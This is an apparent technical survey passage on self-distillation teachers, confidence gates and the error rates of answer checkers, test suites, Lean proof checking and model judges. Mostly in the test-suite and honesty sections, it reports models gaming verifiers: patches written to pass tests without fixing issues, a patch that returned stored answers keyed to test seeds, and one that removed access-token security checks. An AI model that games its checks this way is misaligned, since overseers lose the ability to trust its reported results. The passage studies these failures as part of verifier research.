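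In one example involving an integral, the student continued the words "We saw in the" with "numerator" and a valid simplification. The teacher continued them with "reference solution", which the student will never see when it works alone. Under VISTA, a success like the student's can teach the teacher to stop mentioning the reference. The share of the teacher's responses that mentioned it fell from 63% to 48% during training.

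VISTA beat ordinary self-distillation by 0.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 0.7 at 4 billion and 2.1 at 8 billion. The two smaller gains could easily be noise, especially since each score comes from the best checkpoint for that benchmark.

| Rollouts used to update the teacher | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.8% |
| All | 65.8% |
| A random 60% | 65.6% |
| Rejected by the verifier | 64.5% |
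| Accepted by the verifier | 66.9% |

About half of the gain came from simply moving the teacher toward the student, and the rest came from choosing successful rollouts. The order of the results makes sense, though the differences are small.

Ding and colleagues also report that the teacher kept solving validation problems throughout training, but this is weak evidence that its guidance stayed sound, because its prompt contained the reference answers. In the 100 rollouts whose reasoning they had checked by hand, the number of valid student tokens to which the teacher gave a probability of 5% or less fell from about 24 to 19 per rollout, which is more informative. But the verifier that selects rollouts for VISTA's updates checks only the final answer, so a student that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning can pass its mistakes on to the teacher.

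## Evidence that teachers given wrong solutions can still help

Gating a teacher and checking the solutions shown to a privileged teacher both rest on the idea that wrong answers lead to bad teaching. The strongest evidence against this idea comes from self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student with a solution in its prompt. Several groups have replaced the correct solution with a wrong or irrelevant one, and the student often improved just as much.

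### Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems

Radevski and colleagues ran the most direct test. An expert model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, wrote three solutions to each training problem, and a judge model compared the final answers with the answer key. The researchers kept only the problems with at least one correct and one incorrect solution. They trained 4-billion-parameter students on these problems, with either correct or incorrect solutions in the teacher's prompt, and trained other students to imitate the same solutions directly. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in points, on three text benchmarks and five vision-language benchmarks, which pair questions with images.

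| | Text, correct | Text, incorrect | Vision-language, correct | Vision-language, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | +1.95 | +1.95 | +3.69 | +2.98 |
| Direct imitation | −5.65 | +0.56 | +2.06 | +0.93 |

In self-distillation, who wrote the solution mattered more than whether it was correct. When the teacher saw the student's own correct solutions instead of the expert's, the gains fell to 0.83 points on text and 1.02 on vision-language.

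The exact tie on text is partly luck. Incorrect solutions led to scores about 2 points higher on AIME 2025 and 2.5 points lower on HMMT, and these differences canceled out.

The results for direct imitation are harder to interpret. On vision-language problems, incorrect solutions produced about half the gain of correct ones, as expected if the student copies the errors. But the whole difference comes from WeMath, where correct solutions added 4.47 points and incorrect ones subtracted 1.91. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, incorrect solutions did slightly better (+1.64 against +1.46). On text problems, imitating correct solutions seriously hurt performance and imitating incorrect ones did not, so something other than correctness must be involved. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that self-distillation tolerates wrong solutions than that imitation does not.

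Radevski and colleagues also sorted the vision-language test problems by which models could solve them. On the 3,044 problems that only the expert had solved, self-distillation added 11.8 points with correct solutions and 11.1 with incorrect ones, while imitation added 5.3 and 2.1. On the 906 problems that only the untrained student had solved, self-distillation lowered accuracy by 1.5 points with correct solutions and 3.1 with incorrect ones. A gate is meant to prevent such losses, but the 1.6-point difference between correct and incorrect solutions is small enough to be chance.

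### Why the training signal barely changes

At each token, self-distillation moves the student in a direction given by the teacher's probabilities minus the student's. Radevski and colleagues measured how much this direction depends on the solution. They scored student rollouts on 500 problems with different solutions in the teacher's prompt, then compared each direction with the one from a correct solution. A cosine similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

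| Solution in the teacher's prompt | Vision-language | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A second correct solution | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| An incorrect solution | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| The correct solution with a wrong final answer | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| A correct solution to a different problem | 0.34 | 0.63 |

Giving the teacher an incorrect solution moved the student in nearly the same direction as giving it a second correct one. On vision-language problems, the gap widened in the last tenth of the rollout, where similarity was 0.67 for the incorrect solution and 0.74 for the correct one. Changing only the final answer had little effect except near the end, where similarity fell to 0.90.

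Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the first 20 odd numbers, and the supplied solution correctly reduces this to 20² but writes 40 instead of 400. The teacher can still learn the method from this solution, and most of the student's tokens concern the method. The final answer took up 2.3% of the tokens in vision-language rollouts and 0.7% in text rollouts.

The scores may be only weakly related to correctness in code as well. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* examined the token where the teacher and student disagreed most in each program. That token was unrelated to the program's logic (part of a comment, for example) in 45% to 71% of cases, and it was the main cause of the failure in only 1.1% to 8.9%.

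### How far the result reaches

The incorrect solutions were probably near misses, because the expert had solved every training problem at least once. It wrote three solutions per problem, of which one or two were correct. TGOPD's gate would have opened for an expert with two passes. The experiment did not include problems the expert never solves, where a solution is more likely to go wrong at the start and give the teacher little of value.

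Wrong answers also had little chance to do harm in the text experiment, because 69% of the rollouts hit the 1,024-token limit before stating an answer.

A larger problem is that the students in the text experiment may have learned mostly from something other than the solution. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write long exploratory reasoning before they answer. In this experiment, the student wrote with the mode off and the teacher scored with it on, so the two would disagree even with no solution in the prompt.

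Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, removed the solution from this arrangement. Across three model sizes, average accuracy with thinking on was 53.5% before training, 56.2% after training with solutions and 55.4% after training without them. Training without solutions therefore produced about 70% of the gain seen with them.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found the same pattern with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 384 test problems.

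| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 points |
| The answer to a different problem | 1.67 points |
| The correct answer | 2.41 points |
| A polished correct solution | 3.10 points |

The polished solution's lead over no solution is 1.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 2.41), which is not statistically significant after correcting for the six kinds of reference tested. If a student does nearly as well with no solution as with a correct one, the same setup can't show much about whether the solution has to be correct.

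The text experiment also limited how far each token could contribute to the loss, a common step called clipping. Clipping can reverse the direction of training. In forward KL, a vocabulary token $v$ contributes $q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$, where $q$ is the teacher's probability and $p$ the student's. Once this term exceeds the cap, it is constant and no longer pulls the student toward the teacher. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* proves that the student then trains toward a different target:

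$$r(v) = \begin{cases} Q\,p(v) & \text{if the term for } v \text{ exceeds the cap} \\ q(v) + Q\,p(v) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $Q$ is the teacher's total probability on the capped tokens. Suppose the student gives two tokens 0.5 each and the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The first token's term is about 0.38, well above the cap of 0.05 that Radevski and colleagues used. Its target is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the student becomes less likely to choose the token the teacher prefers. In the paper's own runs, which used a much lower cap, three students moved away from their teachers and became more accurate. Without the cap, they moved closer to their teachers and became less accurate.

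The paper argues that a teacher with a solution discourages reconsidering, so moving away from the teacher makes the student reason for longer. A solution to an unrelated problem has much the same effect. Among tokens whose probability changed appreciably with both kinds of solution, over 91% changed in the same direction. If this explanation is right, a solution's correctness hardly matters in these runs because the student is not learning from its content.

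The vision-language result is therefore the better evidence. That experiment used neither thinking mode nor clipping. A solution to a different problem produced only about a quarter as much signal as a correct solution, so the teacher was evidently using the content of the solutions. The student still gained almost as much from incorrect solutions as from correct ones.

In text experiments, wrong answers can work about as well as correct ones even when the teacher and student use the same mode. Li, Xue and colleagues gave the teacher only a final answer and kept thinking on for both teacher and student. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct answers and to 40.8% or 42.2% with two kinds of wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think fell from 63.5% to 57.4% with correct answers and to 56.9% or 58.9% with wrong ones.

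In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026), the teacher saw a worked solution to a different problem. With thinking off for both models, Qwen3-8B rose from 28.5% to 55.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 45.0% when the teacher saw the right solution. But the prompt still mattered, since Qwen3-4B fell from 23.2% to 1.2% when the teacher saw no solution, and physics solutions caused many repetitive responses.

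These are mostly small models working on mathematics. On tasks where a model acts in several steps, *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of extra information and found that the choice did matter. Observations from the environment and advice about the student's mistakes often helped, while some information was misleading.

### A wrong solution differs from a wrong teacher

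Radevski and colleagues changed a text in the teacher's prompt but not its weights, so the teacher can ignore an error in that text. If the supplied solution says 20² = 40 and the student writes 400, the teacher may still give 400 a high probability because it can do the multiplication itself.

TGOPD's gate tests a separate network on that network's own answer. If the network has learned that 20² is 40, the error is in the same weights that score the student, and the network has no better judgment to use instead. Some of Li, Jiang and colleagues' student models picked up planted errors of this kind.

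So the results with wrong solutions do not contradict TGOPD's gains from gating. But they suggest that a different check, verifying every solution before showing it to a self-teacher, may bring little benefit on problems the expert sometimes solves.

### Wrong scores from a separate teacher

Ding and Zhang's results challenge gating more directly, because their teachers were separate, larger models whose own scores were misleading. The 4-billion-parameter teacher rewarded 40.8% of wrong final answers and penalized 20.4% of right ones. Larger teachers did worse. A 235-billion-parameter teacher penalized 97.8% of right answers and 96.6% of wrong ones, so the sign of its score was almost unrelated to correctness.

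Ding and Zhang attribute this to the growing mismatch between the teacher and the student's text. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), a theoretical study of learning from noisy experts, also describes this problem.

Yet the misleading scores made little difference to the student's accuracy. This conflicts with the usual explanation that gating helps by keeping bad scores away from the student.

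The conflict may come from what these students had to learn. Ding and Zhang developed a method with no teacher and no answer key that penalizes the student's least likely tokens, more strongly where the student is uncertain. It raised Qwen3-1.7B from 13.4% to 48.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 32.1% for distillation. But they trained and tested the model with thinking mode off, and the untrained model already scored 46.6% with it on. Most of the improvement therefore came from recovering an ability the student already had, and a teacher's mistakes can do little harm if the student doesn't need the teacher's knowledge.

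A gate should matter more when the teacher has skills that the student lacks. Xu and Zhang's expert teachers may have such skills, but Ai, Lin and colleagues gained only half a point by discarding a teacher's scores on problems it had failed. How much gating helps is still very uncertain.

### A gate that blocked wrong signals without helping on them

*EchoDistill* trains audio models to answer questions about noisy recordings. The teacher is a copy of the model that is given the clean recording. The audit covers 3,596 examples and separates out those the teacher got wrong.

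| | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where the teacher was wrong | Gave the teacher's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.40% | 39.80% | 33.87% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty toward the teacher | 61.54% | 43.30% | 32.68% |
| EchoDistill without its gate | 61.10% | 40.57% | 34.85% |
| EchoDistill | 62.99% | 42.11% | 34.15% |

Although the gate excluded 97.79% of the signals marked as wrong, the method did 1.19 points worse than the GRPO baseline on examples where the teacher was wrong. Judging from the audit's averages, the teacher was wrong on about 40% of the examples, so the gap is only about 17 answers and could be due to chance.

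The exclusion rate is less impressive given that the GRPO baseline, which has no such gate, reached 98.01% on the same measure. Unlike TGOPD's gate, this one checks the student's answer rather than the teacher's, and it controls only a bonus that the student earns for agreeing with the teacher. The distillation loss still uses the teacher's probabilities on every response, so a wrong teacher can influence the student even when the gate withholds the bonus. The shared mistakes mostly predate training, since the untrained student already gave the teacher's wrong answer 33.87% of the time.

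The gate may still be useful, since removing it lowered overall accuracy by 1.9 points in a single training run. But accuracy fell by about 1.5 points where the teacher was wrong and by slightly more than 2 where it was right. If the gate helped mainly by blocking bad guidance, removing it should have lowered accuracy most where the teacher was wrong.

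## What a verifier can and cannot check

All of these gates depend on a verifier's verdict. A verifier can accept a wrong response (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). Developers mostly use four kinds of verifier: programs that match final answers against a key, tests that run submitted code, checkers for formal proofs, and language models used as judges.

### How to describe a verifier's errors

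A verifier's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 600 of them correct, and the verifier accepts 540 of the correct ones and 5 of the wrong ones. Its precision is 540/545, or about 99%, and its recall is 540/600, or 90%.

Precision depends on how often the model is right, so precision measured on easy problems does not apply to hard ones. The verifier in this example accepts 5 of 400 wrong answers, or 1.25%. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were correct and the verifier's error rates stayed the same, it would accept 45 correct answers and about 12 wrong ones, for a precision of 79%. Precision is lowest on problems the teacher usually gets wrong, where a gate matters most.

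Verifier errors also differ in where they come from. In a verdict error, the verifier misapplies its standard, as when a checker that should treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal rejects 0.5. In a specification error, the verifier applies its standard correctly but the standard is wrong, perhaps because the answer key has a misprint or a test requires something the problem didn't state. Better checking software can fix verdict errors, but someone has to correct the task to fix a specification error. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics problems, separates the two in its audit and returns faulty task descriptions and faulty checking programs to the respective stages that wrote them.

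In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models proposed counterexamples to mathematical claims and a program checked them. An author with graduate training reviewed 177 of the verdicts by hand and agreed with 173. The errors included both false acceptances and false rejections. The checking program was not at fault in either of the two false rejections, and at least one came from the format instructions given to the models.

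### Matching answers

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the key. It ignores the reasoning before that answer. Its usual mistake is to reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. Precision was at least 0.99 throughout. Each checker's average recall was between 0.86 and 0.93, though the simplest checker's recall fell to 0.78 on one difficult dataset. The correct answers they rejected included 45° where the key had π/4. On general science questions, whose answers vary more in form, recall was only 0.35 to 0.58.

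Recall was also lower on answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult problems that only strong models can solve and that the checkers misjudge. Teachers are usually strong models, so their answers are probably among the harder to check.

Many verifier errors come from trivial differences in how an answer is written. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a final period. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two that accepted the fewest were different settings of the same library. In that library's default setting, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, and these should be easy to fix. These figures are not error rates for real responses, because models don't produce each kind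 of rewrite in the proportions Xin chose.

One of the four checkers crashed or ran out of time on 12.7% of the rewrites and accepted all the others. If the training code counts a missing verdict as a failure, each crash or timeout becomes a false rejection.

The same checker also made serious false acceptances because it allowed numerical answers to differ from the key by up to one part in 10,000. That tolerance is sensible for rounded decimals but not for counting. For example, eight people can stand in line in 40,320 ways, but this checker would accept 40,319. In Xin's tests, it accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct number was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. This error is systematic, meaning it recurs whenever the problem or response has a particular feature.

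### Running tests

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It doesn't test the program's behavior on other inputs, and it usually doesn't test security or readability either. A suite can accept an incorrect program because it has too few tests, or reject a correct one because a test is wrong.

MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task, while an extended version called MBPP+ has about 105. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small model using the original tests and examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extended ones. Only 47.6% were confirmed as wrong, so failing the stricter suite is weak evidence of a real bug. Rerunning a fixed suite cannot expose a wrong program that passes it, because the program will pass every time.

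Tests for larger programs have similar gaps. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks based on real issues in open-source Python projects. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) had language models write patches meant to pass a task's tests without solving the issue. A patch counted as wrong if it behaved differently from the project's own fix on at least one extra input.

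| Attacking model | Tasks that accepted a wrong patch | Counting only inputs the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |

The last column is the safer measure, because a patch that differs from the original fix in some unmentioned case may be a valid alternative. An earlier version of the audit gave a rate of 28.6% for the first model, which *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, cites as 28.5%. The earlier rate was too high, because on three of the 49 tasks the only "wrong" patches that passed were the real fix.

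These rates come from deliberate attacks, whereas a teacher answering a probe is normally trying to solve the problem. Rajan's check of 873 patches is a better guide. The patches had all passed their tests and become training data for a coding agent, and none was a copy of the reference fix. A model reviewer classified 6.9% of them as wrong. Two further model reviews broadly supported this estimate, though no person checked the labels.

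Verifiers also often reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models could not solve consistently. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they required functionality that the task description left out. One test suite imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses another name fails. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, but the flawed tasks in this sample alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

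These are specification errors, and they are hard to remove. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor benchmark, were broken. The maintainers then repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks, but Rajan's attacks still found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. Stricter tests written by a model may stop accepting wrong patches but start rejecting correct ones. In Rajan's repair experiment, 61.9% of the new tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct patch.

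Verifiers can have much lower error rates when developers test them. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) audited a verifier for scientific computing on 1,200 cases and found a false acceptance rate of 0.38% and a false rejection rate of 1.5%. In all six false rejections, two different meshes described the same surface. A smaller audit with human reviewers found that both rates were 2%.

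### Checking formal proofs

Formal proof checking gives the most reliable verdicts of the four. The claim and its proof are written in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel cannot accept a proof in ordinary English, even a perfect one, until it is translated.

A proof that passes establishes the formal statement, but the kernel does not check whether that statement expresses the original problem. In Lean, for example, subtraction between natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that if a − b = 0, then a = b, and the translator declares a and b to be natural numbers. The formal statement is false, since a = 2 and b = 3 is a counterexample, so even a teacher that understands the problem perfectly would fail every probe.

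A bad translation can also make a problem trivial. An early formal statement in the CombiBench benchmark assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of a certain object. But zero always satisfies Lean's definition of a period, so the assumption was contradictory. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a proof could pass without containing any of the intended mathematics.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 formal problems from five benchmarks and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases they also proved the defect, for instance by finding a counterexample. Many of the variants are copies of one another, so these counts do not give an error rate.

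Verdict errors are rarer and usually come from the software around the kernel. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let one proof-search command report success without an ordinary kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three claimed proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

The checks on the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, covered both the statement and the proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement, and two independent tools confirmed that the 17-million-line library proved exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed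 that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which ruled out an added axiom that assumed the conclusion.

Running more proof checkers could not have replaced the experts' review of the statement, because every checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A training set with thousands of machine-translated problems is unlikely to get a comparable review.

### Asking a model to judge

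A model judge reads the response, usually alongside the answer key, and decides whether it is correct. It can recognize that 180 minutes is 3 hours without a rule for converting units. It can also assess work that has no answer key. A judge can be prompted to examine anything, including the reasoning, but its verdict depends on how well the model reads the response.

Judges tend to accept too much. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, studied both a model judge and a rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi report these error rates from their work on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

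| | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% |

If half the responses were correct, the judge's precision would be only 71%. Other models can err in the opposite direction. One reward model in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted 2.0% of wrong ones.

A developer can limit a judge to reconsidering answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. In Huang and colleagues' tests, doing this with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge raised average recall from 0.93 to 0.96 and lowered average precision from 0.99 to 0.98. This looks like a good trade on ordinary answers, but some judges also accept responses with no real content, a weakness that a test on ordinary answers will not reveal.

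If a program can check a claim, it is usually better to run the program than to rely on a judge. Rajan's judge made 61 claims that could be checked this way, each saying that a new test would block a particular wrong patch. Of these claims, 31 were correct.

### Checking the answer or checking each step

Answer matching is an outcome check, which tests only the result, while a step check tests the reasoning that led to it. Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and a teacher multiplies the number of terms by their average.

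| | Teacher's solution | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Number of terms | 21 | 20 |
| Average | 10 | 10.5 |
| Sum | 210 | 210 |

An answer checker accepts this solution because its two mistakes cancel, but a step checker rejects it at the first line. The solution counts one term too many and makes the average half a unit too low. These mistakes would not cancel for the numbers from 5 to 20, because they would give 17 × 12 = 204 instead of 16 × 12.5 = 200. Even on the original problem, this teacher may penalize a student who correctly counts 20 terms.

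Right answers with faulty reasoning seem to be fairly common on hard problems. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) used a model to audit 105 solutions to difficult science questions. The model rejected the reasoning in 25 of the 92 solutions that matched the answer key, or 27%. It did not see all the intermediate work and no person checked its decisions, so the true share could be quite different. A verification system had already certified all 105 solutions, so two checks of the same reasoning can give very different results.

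Programs can also check some steps. In *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (Liu and Xie, 2026), a model wrote its solutions as a series of small Python functions, each with hidden tests where possible. After reinforcement learning, 67.5% of its final answers were correct, but only 52.25% of its solutions also passed every other check. Nearly a quarter of the solutions with correct answers therefore failed another check, although a few of these failures may have been due to format rather than reasoning.

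One of Liu and Xie's examples shows what the extra tests can catch. The problem asks how likely it is that nⁿ + 50 and n + 1 have no common factor when n is chosen at random from a very large range. For even n, this depends on whether n + 1 shares a factor with 51, and for odd n, with 49. A faulty solution uses 49 in both cases. Its program runs without errors and returns the solution's answer, 6/7, but the correct answer is 265/357. Comparing the answer with the key would reveal that it is wrong, but testing the function for even numbers also locates the mistake. When n is 2, the two numbers are 54 and 3, which share a factor of 3, but the faulty function finds none.

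The drawback of checking each step is that someone has to write a test for each function, and any of those tests can be too strict or too loose. A step checker may also reject a valid shortcut if its tests were written for a longer route.

### Qualities of a teacher that answer checks miss

A correct answer can hide poor calibration as well as unsound reasoning, and calibration matters because distillation uses the teacher's probabilities. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. Suppose a student gives probability 0.5 to the first token of a valid but unusual method. One teacher gives that token 0.3, and another, far too confident in the usual method, gives it 0.001. Both teachers can solve the problem the usual way and pass every probe, but the student's token gets an advantage of −0.5 from the first and −6.2 from the second.

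An answer check also doesn't measure honesty. A response can pass even if it falsely claims that the model verified its result or presents a guess as a derivation. Code can be deceptive in a similar way. One of the accepted patches in Rajan's training-data audit identified the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. It passed the test suite but would fail on any other seed.

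A verifier also needs separate tests for safe conduct. Another accepted patch in that audit removed two checks from a service that issues access tokens, one for an encrypted connection and one for an approved signature method. A developer could add tests for both, but the verifier would still not detect the removal of any other safeguard.

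## How verifier errors pass through the gate

Because a gate acts only on the verifier's verdicts, false acceptances can let an unreliable teacher supervise, and false rejections can shut out a reliable one. How often this happens depends on the verifier's error rates, how well the teacher does on the problems, and whether the same error recurs across probes. The gate calculations in this section are illustrations with chosen error rates, not measurements of a real gate.

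### What a passed probe is worth

Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, and the teacher writes a single probe. If the teacher solves a fraction $s$ of problems of this kind, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an accepted answer is correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{0.90\,s}{0.90\,s + 0.05\,(1-s)}$$

If a teacher solves 80% of such problems, the share of its accepted answers that are correct is 0.72/0.73, or 98.6%. If it solves 5% of them, the share is 0.045/0.0925, or 48.6%. A pass is still strong evidence in the second case, since it raises the chance that an answer is correct almost tenfold, but slightly more than half of the accepted answers are wrong.

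Requiring two passes out of three helps a great deal. This verifier accepts each probe with probability $R = 0.05 + 0.85s$, so the gate opens with probability $3R^2 - 2R^3$, as before.

| Teacher's true success rate | Gate opens, perfect verifier | Gate opens, this verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.024 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.821 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.972 |

The errors more than triple how often the gate opens for the teacher that solves 5% of the problems, but the gate still opens only about once in 40 tries. Developers would have little to worry about if real verifiers made errors of this size, independently on each probe.

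### When more probes do not help

Whether a verifier's errors are independent matters more than its error rate. Suppose a teacher is always wrong, the gate requires two thirds of the probes to pass, and two verifiers each accept 30% of wrong answers. The first verifier errs independently on each probe, while the second always errs on the same 30% of problems and never on the others.

| Probes | Independent errors | Errors on the same 30% of problems |
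|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.025 | 0.30 |

Tripling the number of probes nearly eliminates the issue when errors are independent, but with the second verifier the gate opens on 30% of problems no matter how many probes the teacher writes.

This is because probes estimate $R$, the verifier's acceptance rate. *Verify Before You Distill* points out that the pass rate of $K$ probes is an unbiased estimate of $R$ with variance $R(1-R)/K$. That is true for both verifiers. But on a problem where the second verifier always errs, $R$ equals 1 for a teacher that is never right, so any additional probes also pass.

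Many real errors fall between these extremes because they depend on the answer. A fixed test suite gives the same program the same verdict every time, so errors can average out only if the teacher's answers vary. If the teacher makes a different mistake on each probe and the suite catches most of them, the gate will usually stay closed, but if the teacher writes the same wrong program three times and the suite accepts it, the gate opens. A teacher's most consistent mistakes are therefore the least likely to average out, and they can also do the student the most harm.

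Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which a rule-based checker's failures on eight responses to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. As a rough illustration, suppose the 30% verifier gave every probe the same verdict on 53% of problems and erred independently on the rest, which would produce that correlation. The gate would then open for the always-wrong teacher with probability 0.26 at three probes and 0.17 at nine. Extra probes would help, but far less than in the calculation that assumes independent errors.

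### The same verifier grades the student

When TGOPD's gate closes, the student trains with GRPO on verdicts from the same verifier, so the verifier's errors can enter training through either the gate or GRPO. Research on the GRPO route is much more advanced. The five studies below all train a model directly on the verifier's reward, with no teacher or gate. Their results apply to the GRPO route with little adjustment, but to the gate only by inference.

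For random errors, the important quantity is

$$J = 1 - \text{false acceptance rate} - \text{false rejection rate}$$

A correct rollout's average reward is one minus the false rejection rate, and a wrong rollout's is the false acceptance rate, so $J$ is the first minus the second. In the earlier GRPO example, with one correct rollout in four, the advantages were +0.75 and −0.25. With the 5% and 10% error rates above, $J$ is 0.85, so the average advantages shrink to about +0.64 and −0.21 but keep their signs. If $J$ is zero, correct and wrong rollouts receive the same reward on average, and if it is negative, wrong ones receive more.

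Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. In their simplest model, the student gives either a right or a wrong kind of solution, and the probability $p$ of the wrong kind changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. The sign of $J$ alone decides whether $p$ falls or rises. As long as $J$ is positive, errors change the speed of learning but not where it ends.

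To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and flipped the test results at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table gives its accuracy afterward, averaged over five runs. The last two columns come from applying the two-of-three gate formula to the same error rates, not from the experiment.

| Wrong accepted | Correct rejected | $J$ | Accuracy after GRPO | Gate opens, teacher always wrong | Gate opens, teacher always right |
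|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | 0 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | 0.78 | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The accuracies follow the predicted order, and training fails badly once $J$ is negative. The results are weaker evidence that errors only slow learning, because all the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisier ones were still behind. Nobody knows whether those runs would have caught up.

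The two rows with $J = 0.3$ show why $J$ is not enough to describe a gate. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels any credit that the verifier gives to right and wrong rollouts alike. A gate instead compares the teacher's acceptance rate with a fixed threshold, and that rate is the false acceptance rate plus $J$ times the teacher's success rate. Rad and colleagues' student still learned something from a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers, but as a gate, that verifier would let a teacher that is always wrong supervise nearly four problems in five. A verifier that accepts no wrong answers but rejects 70% of right ones would never admit that teacher and would usually reject a perfect one.

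### Random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training can withstand a fair amount of random error. They trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP. Each time a problem came up, they decided at random, with a set probability, whether to reverse every test result for its whole group of rollouts. At error rates up to 20%, the final score stayed within one point of the score from clean training. It was about two points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40% and above. The intervals are wide enough that the losses could be larger. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

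The algebra explains most of this. Reversing every verdict in a group reverses every advantage, so if this happens to a group with probability $p$, the average advantage is $1 - 2p$ times the clean one. At 20%, the student still gets 60% of the clean signal on average, in the right direction.

Errors on individual rollouts hurt performance more than errors on whole groups. At a 10% error rate, individual errors lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while whole-group errors lowered it to 0.891, although the 0.864 figure comes from only two runs. Individual errors can scramble the ranking in any group, whereas whole-group errors at this rate leave 90% of groups unaffected.

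For a gate, by contrast, errors shared across probes do more harm than independent ones. Suppose that 10% of the time an error reversed the verdicts on all of the teacher's probes at once. An always-wrong teacher would then pass 10% of the time, however many probes there were. If each of three probes instead had an independent 10% error rate, the teacher would pass only 2.8% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that a gate will tolerate a noise level that GRPO tolerated.

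### Errors the student can learn to trigger

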